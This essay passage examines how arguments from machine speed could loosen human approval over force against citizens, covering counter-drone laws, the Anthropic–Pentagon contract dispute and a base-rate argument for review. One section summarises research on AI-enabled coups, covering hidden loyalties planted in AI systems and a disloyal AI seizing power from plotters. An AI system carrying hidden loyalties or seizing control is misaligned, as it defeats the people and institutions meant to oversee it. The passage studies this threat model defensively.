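The case is only partly reassuring. The delegation was secret, so for decades the public could not object to it. The analyst Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific around 1960, reported that commanders there had passed similar authority to their subordinates. The limits on targets held better than the limits on who could use the weapons. Nuclear weapons are also useless for policing, a safeguard that small armed drones lack.

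### Is machine speed a securitizing move?

Some researchers treat talk of an AI race as a way of declaring a threat. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that such talk could encourage developers to neglect safety even if nobody was racing. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build human-level AI, although American companies and officials often cited such a race as a reason to avoid regulation. In 2021 Jinghan Zeng used securitization theory to argue that China's central government presents AI as a security matter partly to mobilize local officials, companies and the public. Each government can then cite the other's warnings as evidence of a threat.

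The argument from machine speed also fits the Copenhagen School's account of a securitizing move, but the measure it supports may be permanent. Blair had to persuade the House of Commons to support one war, whereas a legislature that gives machines standing authority to act without human approval may have no later decision to make.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply, with evidence, that the threat is real. Ukraine and Russia both use drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their operators. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that policy has to take account of "what the adversaries are doing". Calling this argument a securitizing move does not show that it is wrong.

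The time budget is a better test, because it requires officials to name a weapon, a warning time and an approval time. Some of those figures will be secret, but the Pentagon could give them to the congressional committees that oversee it. Otherwise legislators would have to take the word of the department that wants the authority, the weakness Madison saw in 1798.

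## Whether that argument could remove checks on force against citizens

Missiles and drones can arrive too quickly for a human to approve the response, and American rules already let some weapons fire at them without the usual reviews. Those weapons hit objects, and the exemption gives nobody power over a person. But an exemption made for foreign enemies could end up being applied to citizens. Police could gain access to the military's systems, or agencies could use methods at home that they developed abroad. A government could demand software contracts without limits, removing limits that also protected its own people. Officials could also classify citizens as part of the enemy.

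### Counter-drone powers

A drone over a stadium moves as fast as a drone over an army base, so the case for skipping approval applies equally to both. In 2016 Congress let the Pentagon disable drones that threatened certain military sites. In 2018 it gave similar powers to the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security. In December 2025 the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defence law, extended them to state and local police and prison officers who complete federal training. Taking over a drone requires intercepting its radio signals, which could break the wiretapping laws, so Congress exempted the officers from those laws. The exemption makes sense, because no judge could issue a warrant in the 50 seconds that a drone might allow. Within nine years, however, a power designed for military bases had reached town police, who mostly encounter drones belonging to people in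 their own country.

Officials have also cited the danger from drones to justify restrictions that did not depend on reacting within seconds. In October 2025, during immigration raids in Chicago, the Federal Aviation Administration banned most drone flights over much of the area for nearly two weeks at Homeland Security's request. The ban also stopped news photographers from filming the raids from the air. In February 2026, border officers near El Paso used an anti-drone laser that the Pentagon had lent them, and news organizations reported that the officers had fired it at a party balloon.

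The counter-evidence is that Congress voted openly on each extension and set expiry dates. The powers also cover aircraft, not people, so a police officer who brings down a drone and finds its pilot still has to follow the ordinary rules on arrest and force.

### The boomerang effect

In *Perfecting Tyranny* (2014), the economists Christopher Coyne and Abigail Hall argue that a government intervening abroad faces weak limits or none, so it can try out ways of controlling people that would meet resistance at home. Under certain conditions, these methods return. Veterans bring back skills, agencies reorganize around those skills, and the equipment becomes cheaper. In *Tyranny Comes Home*, they call this the "boomerang effect". One of their examples is SWAT, the heavily armed police team. John Nelson, who proposed the Los Angeles version in the 1960s, had served in a Marine reconnaissance unit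 in Vietnam.

If Coyne and Hall are right, an exemption for enemies that attack at machine speed is risky because it would loosen the limits abroad and give the armed forces years of practice with systems that fire without human approval. But Coyne and Hall mostly study methods that were used abroad and then brought home. To know how often this happens, one would also need to count the methods that stayed abroad, such as cluster bombs.

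The best-studied case is military equipment in American policing. Since the 1990s the Pentagon has given police forces surplus goods worth more than $7 billion, including rifles and armoured vehicles. Casey Delehanty and colleagues (2017) compared counties in four states from 2006 to 2014. They estimated that a county receiving the most equipment would have more than twice as many police killings as one receiving none. Violent places may ask for more equipment, so the researchers also counted dogs killed by police, a number that should depend less on local crime, and found a similar pattern.

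Two other studies from 2017 credited the equipment with reducing crime. Anna Gunderson and colleagues (2021) found that the early records were unreliable and that the benefit disappeared in better data. Delehanty's study used records from the same programme, so its result may also be unreliable. Kenneth Lowande (2021) had a cleaner test because President Barack Obama ordered police to return some items in 2015. Losing them had no detectable effect on violent crime or officers' safety. The equipment seems to have done little good, and the evidence that it caused deaths is suggestive at best.

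Public opposition can also stop a weapon from being used at home. In 2016 Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman who had shot dead five officers. In late 2022 San Francisco's legislators voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. A person controlled the robot in Dallas, and San Francisco's plan also called for a human operator.

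### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Armed forces now depend on software whose makers set conditions on its use, so private contracts have become an unusual check on force. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the largely undisputed facts of the main dispute. American defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

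Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions* (2026), he supported lawful foreign intelligence work and objected only to using AI to surveil the public at home.

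The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law, rather than a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Michael, its technology chief, compared Claude to an aircraft, whose maker does not tell the air force where to fly. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to Trump, agrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations. Government lawyers added that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026).

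Michael also appealed to the need for speed. In an interview transcribed in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), he said he had put his example of a hypersonic missile to Anthropic's leaders and they had answered, "call me". Semafor's *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* reports that Anthropic called the accusation "patently false", and that sources familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a version with an intercontinental missile, which Anthropic also denied.

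Whichever account of the conversation is right, a telephone call could not have delayed the shot. Lin found that once the military has a model, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model, or shut it down. The limit was a promise in a contract, and a commander could have broken it in an emergency and argued about it later. Claude might have refused a request, as a commercial version did at a public health agency in 2025, but the military can test for such refusals before it relies on a model.

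The argument from speed applies even less to surveillance. Assembling files on millions of Americans takes weeks, and a missile crew does not need them. Yet "all lawful uses" would have removed both of Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal. That is reassuring only if the law prohibits the practice. An agency needs a warrant to demand location records from a telephone company, but it can buy such records from data brokers, and AI makes them much easier to combine. ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, told an appeals court that this made Anthropic's limits important.

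On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that if it did not agree within days to supply Claude without restrictions, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the two threats treated the company as both dangerous and essential. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in August that these measures were unlawful retaliation for criticism. Judge Lin noted that the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" on a contract. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

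In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a separate designation under another law. The 2–1 majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that openly enforcing restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes. In April the court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed one company's possible losses against judges managing military technology "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026),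 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

According to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026), 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September. OpenAI had signed its own agreement within hours of the February order. It said the deal kept similar limits, which Amodei dismissed in an internal memo as "safety theater".

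The dispute shows how the demands of war can remove a limit that protected citizens, though it doesn't show that anyone then used Claude or another model against citizens. A company's terms are also a poor substitute for law, because voters cannot remove the company's chief executive, the company may change its mind, and it cannot see whether the customer complies.

### Citizens classified as enemies

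Officials can also change whom an exemption covers without changing its wording. Since September 2025 the United States has attacked boats that it says carry drugs, and the administration has told Congress that the country is in an armed conflict with the cartels. The strikes had killed more than 100 people by the end of that year. The boats take hours to reach land, and the Coast Guard regularly stops such vessels and arrests their crews. Killing replaced arrest because the administration classified the campaign as war, not because there was too little time to stop the boats.

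The people on the boats were mostly foreigners, and American citizens have stronger protection. In 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that a citizen whom the government held as an enemy fighter must be able to challenge that label before a neutral decision-maker. A citizen who is killed rather than captured has no chance to do so. In 2011 an American drone in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, a citizen whom the government accused of planning attacks for al-Qaeda. A judge had dismissed his father's lawsuit to prevent the killing. In 2013 the attorney general wrote that the president had no authority to use an armed drone against an American "not engaged in combat on American soil". How much that limit protects citizens depends on who decides what counts as combat, so the wider meanings that governments have given to foreign direction matter here.

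### Losing the people who can refuse

In Seoul in 2024, some officers slowed or ignored their orders. Even dictators now rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the state. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that AI able to outperform the best human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking could replace these people. They think heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies could then stage a coup, even in an established democracy.

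They identify three dangers. A leader could have AI systems built to obey that leader personally, someone could hide such a loyalty in systems that appear to serve everyone, or a small group could keep the strongest AI for itself. Their remedies include building systems that refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders look for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to powerful AI.

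The machine-speed argument gives a government an honest reason to replace soldiers quickly, before anyone has settled what the replacements should refuse to do. Software can be designed to disobey an unlawful order, and it would not be tired or afraid of its commander. But the ruling in Washington shows that the Pentagon can treat built-in restrictions as a defect. An army has good reason to avoid software that might reject a lawful order in battle, but software that never refuses would also obey an unlawful order.

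The scenario described by Davidson and colleagues is open to several objections. It requires abilities well beyond those of today's military software, and enough armed machines to hold a country. People still load, repair and charge these machines, and could stop. Rivals may have strong AI too. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, readers also argued about how a human coup would affect the chance of AI itself taking power. A coup in which the AI handed control back to its user would suggest that it was obedient. One reader replied that plotters would have few people to control the AI they had to trust, which would make it easier for a disloyal system to seize power.

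### Reasons to think the worry is overstated

Police rarely have to act as quickly as missile defences do. A crowd that refuses to leave a square gives a commander minutes at least, and often days. A man barricaded in a house may give hours. When an officer has only a second because someone is aiming a gun, the law already lets the officer shoot without asking permission. The machine-speed argument therefore has little relevance to policing, and a government that used it to justify automatic force against a march would have to explain why it could not wait.

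The law also treats military defence and domestic policing differently. The American exemption covers only force against objects, and the Supreme Court has held since 1985 that police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who poses no serious danger. The European Union's AI Act excludes defence, as Constantin notes, but it applies when police use a military system for law enforcement. The act also excludes national security, so a government might avoid it by classifying domestic surveillance as national security.

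No democracy is known to have cited the speed of an enemy's machines to drop human approval for force against its own citizens. Some cases come close in one respect. In March 2020 Israel's government let its security service, the Shin Bet, use a secret counterterrorism system to trace Covid patients' contacts through their phones, partly because it was faster than interviews, but this involved no force. The Supreme Court soon ruled that the tracing had to be authorized by law, and in 2021 it restricted it mainly to patients who would not cooperate with interviewers. In Dallas, police used a machine to kill a citizen, but they chose the moment themselves, after hours of negotiation.

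This clean record is reassuring but short. Suppose 30 democracies have had suitable technology for five years each, or 150 years of combined experience, without a case. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the yearly risk could still be as high as 3 in 150, or 2 per cent. At that rate, a country would have about a one in three chance of making the move within 20 years. The true risk may be far lower, but this is too little experience to establish that. Cases could also be missing from the public record because the rules were secret, as Eisenhower's nuclear instructions were for decades.

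### What review adds

A simple calculation shows why it matters whether anyone examines a leader's claims of danger. Suppose a danger is real in 10 per cent of situations, and the leader always reports real dangers. In the other 90 per cent, the leader falsely claims a danger 30 per cent of the time. In 1,000 situations, the leader would make 100 true claims and 270 false ones, so only 27 per cent of the claims would be true. A reviewer who approved 95 per cent of the true claims and 20 per cent of the false ones would approve 95 true claims and 54 false ones, so about 64 per cent of the approved claims would be true.

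| In 1,000 situations | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Real dangers the leader acts on | 100 | 95 |
| False claims the leader acts on | 270 | 54 |
| Share of actions that answer a real danger | 27% | 64% |

With these illustrative numbers, dropping the review for speed lets the leader act on five more real dangers but also on 216 more false claims. That is worthwhile only if missing one real danger does more than 43 times as much harm as acting on one false claim. This may well be true of a missile heading for a city, but it is almost certainly not true of a protest that the government says a foreign power controls.

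The frequency of real dangers matters just as much. On a battlefield where 90 per cent of alarms concern a real attack, about 97 per cent of claims would be true without any review, even if the leader lied as often as before when there was no attack. The same rule would perform badly in a country where few alarms are real. This is the best reason not to extend a battlefield exemption to force used at home, and it holds even if nobody's motives are worse there.

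Reviewers have to be able to disagree with the leader. If they see only the evidence that the leader selects and approve 80 per cent of false claims, the share of claims that are true rises from 27 per cent before review to 31 per cent among those approved. Review can also deter lying. If the prospect of review led leaders to make false claims in 10 per cent of quiet situations instead of 30 per cent, more than half of all claims would be true before reviewers rejected any.

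Reviewing the use of force afterwards saves time and keeps this deterrent, but it cannot undo a killing. A real danger can still serve as a pretext, so a reviewer also has to ask whether the measure fits the danger.

### Questions to ask of a machine-speed claim

A time budget can show whether an incoming weapon leaves too little time for checks. If the exemption also covers work that takes days, such as searching Americans' records, officials need another reason to exempt that work.

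The risk to citizens depends partly on whether the rule covers only foreign threats. A rule that permits fire at incoming missiles is safer than one that permits action against "threats", because "threats" could be interpreted to include demonstrators. The rule should also say whether police may borrow the system, and require a new vote before they do. Congress voted before it gave counter-drone powers to local police, but each vote made the next one easier.

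Any exemption from these checks should expire unless the legislature votes to continue it. An end date does little if a notice can extend it, as with American national emergencies. The department that wants the exemption should also have to show how often it actually ran out of time.

Automated weapons make a use of force easier to review afterwards, because a system that decides in a second can also record what its sensors detected and why it fired. An outside reviewer needs to get those records before the agency summarizes them, and needs the power to suspend the exemption if they do not support the official account.
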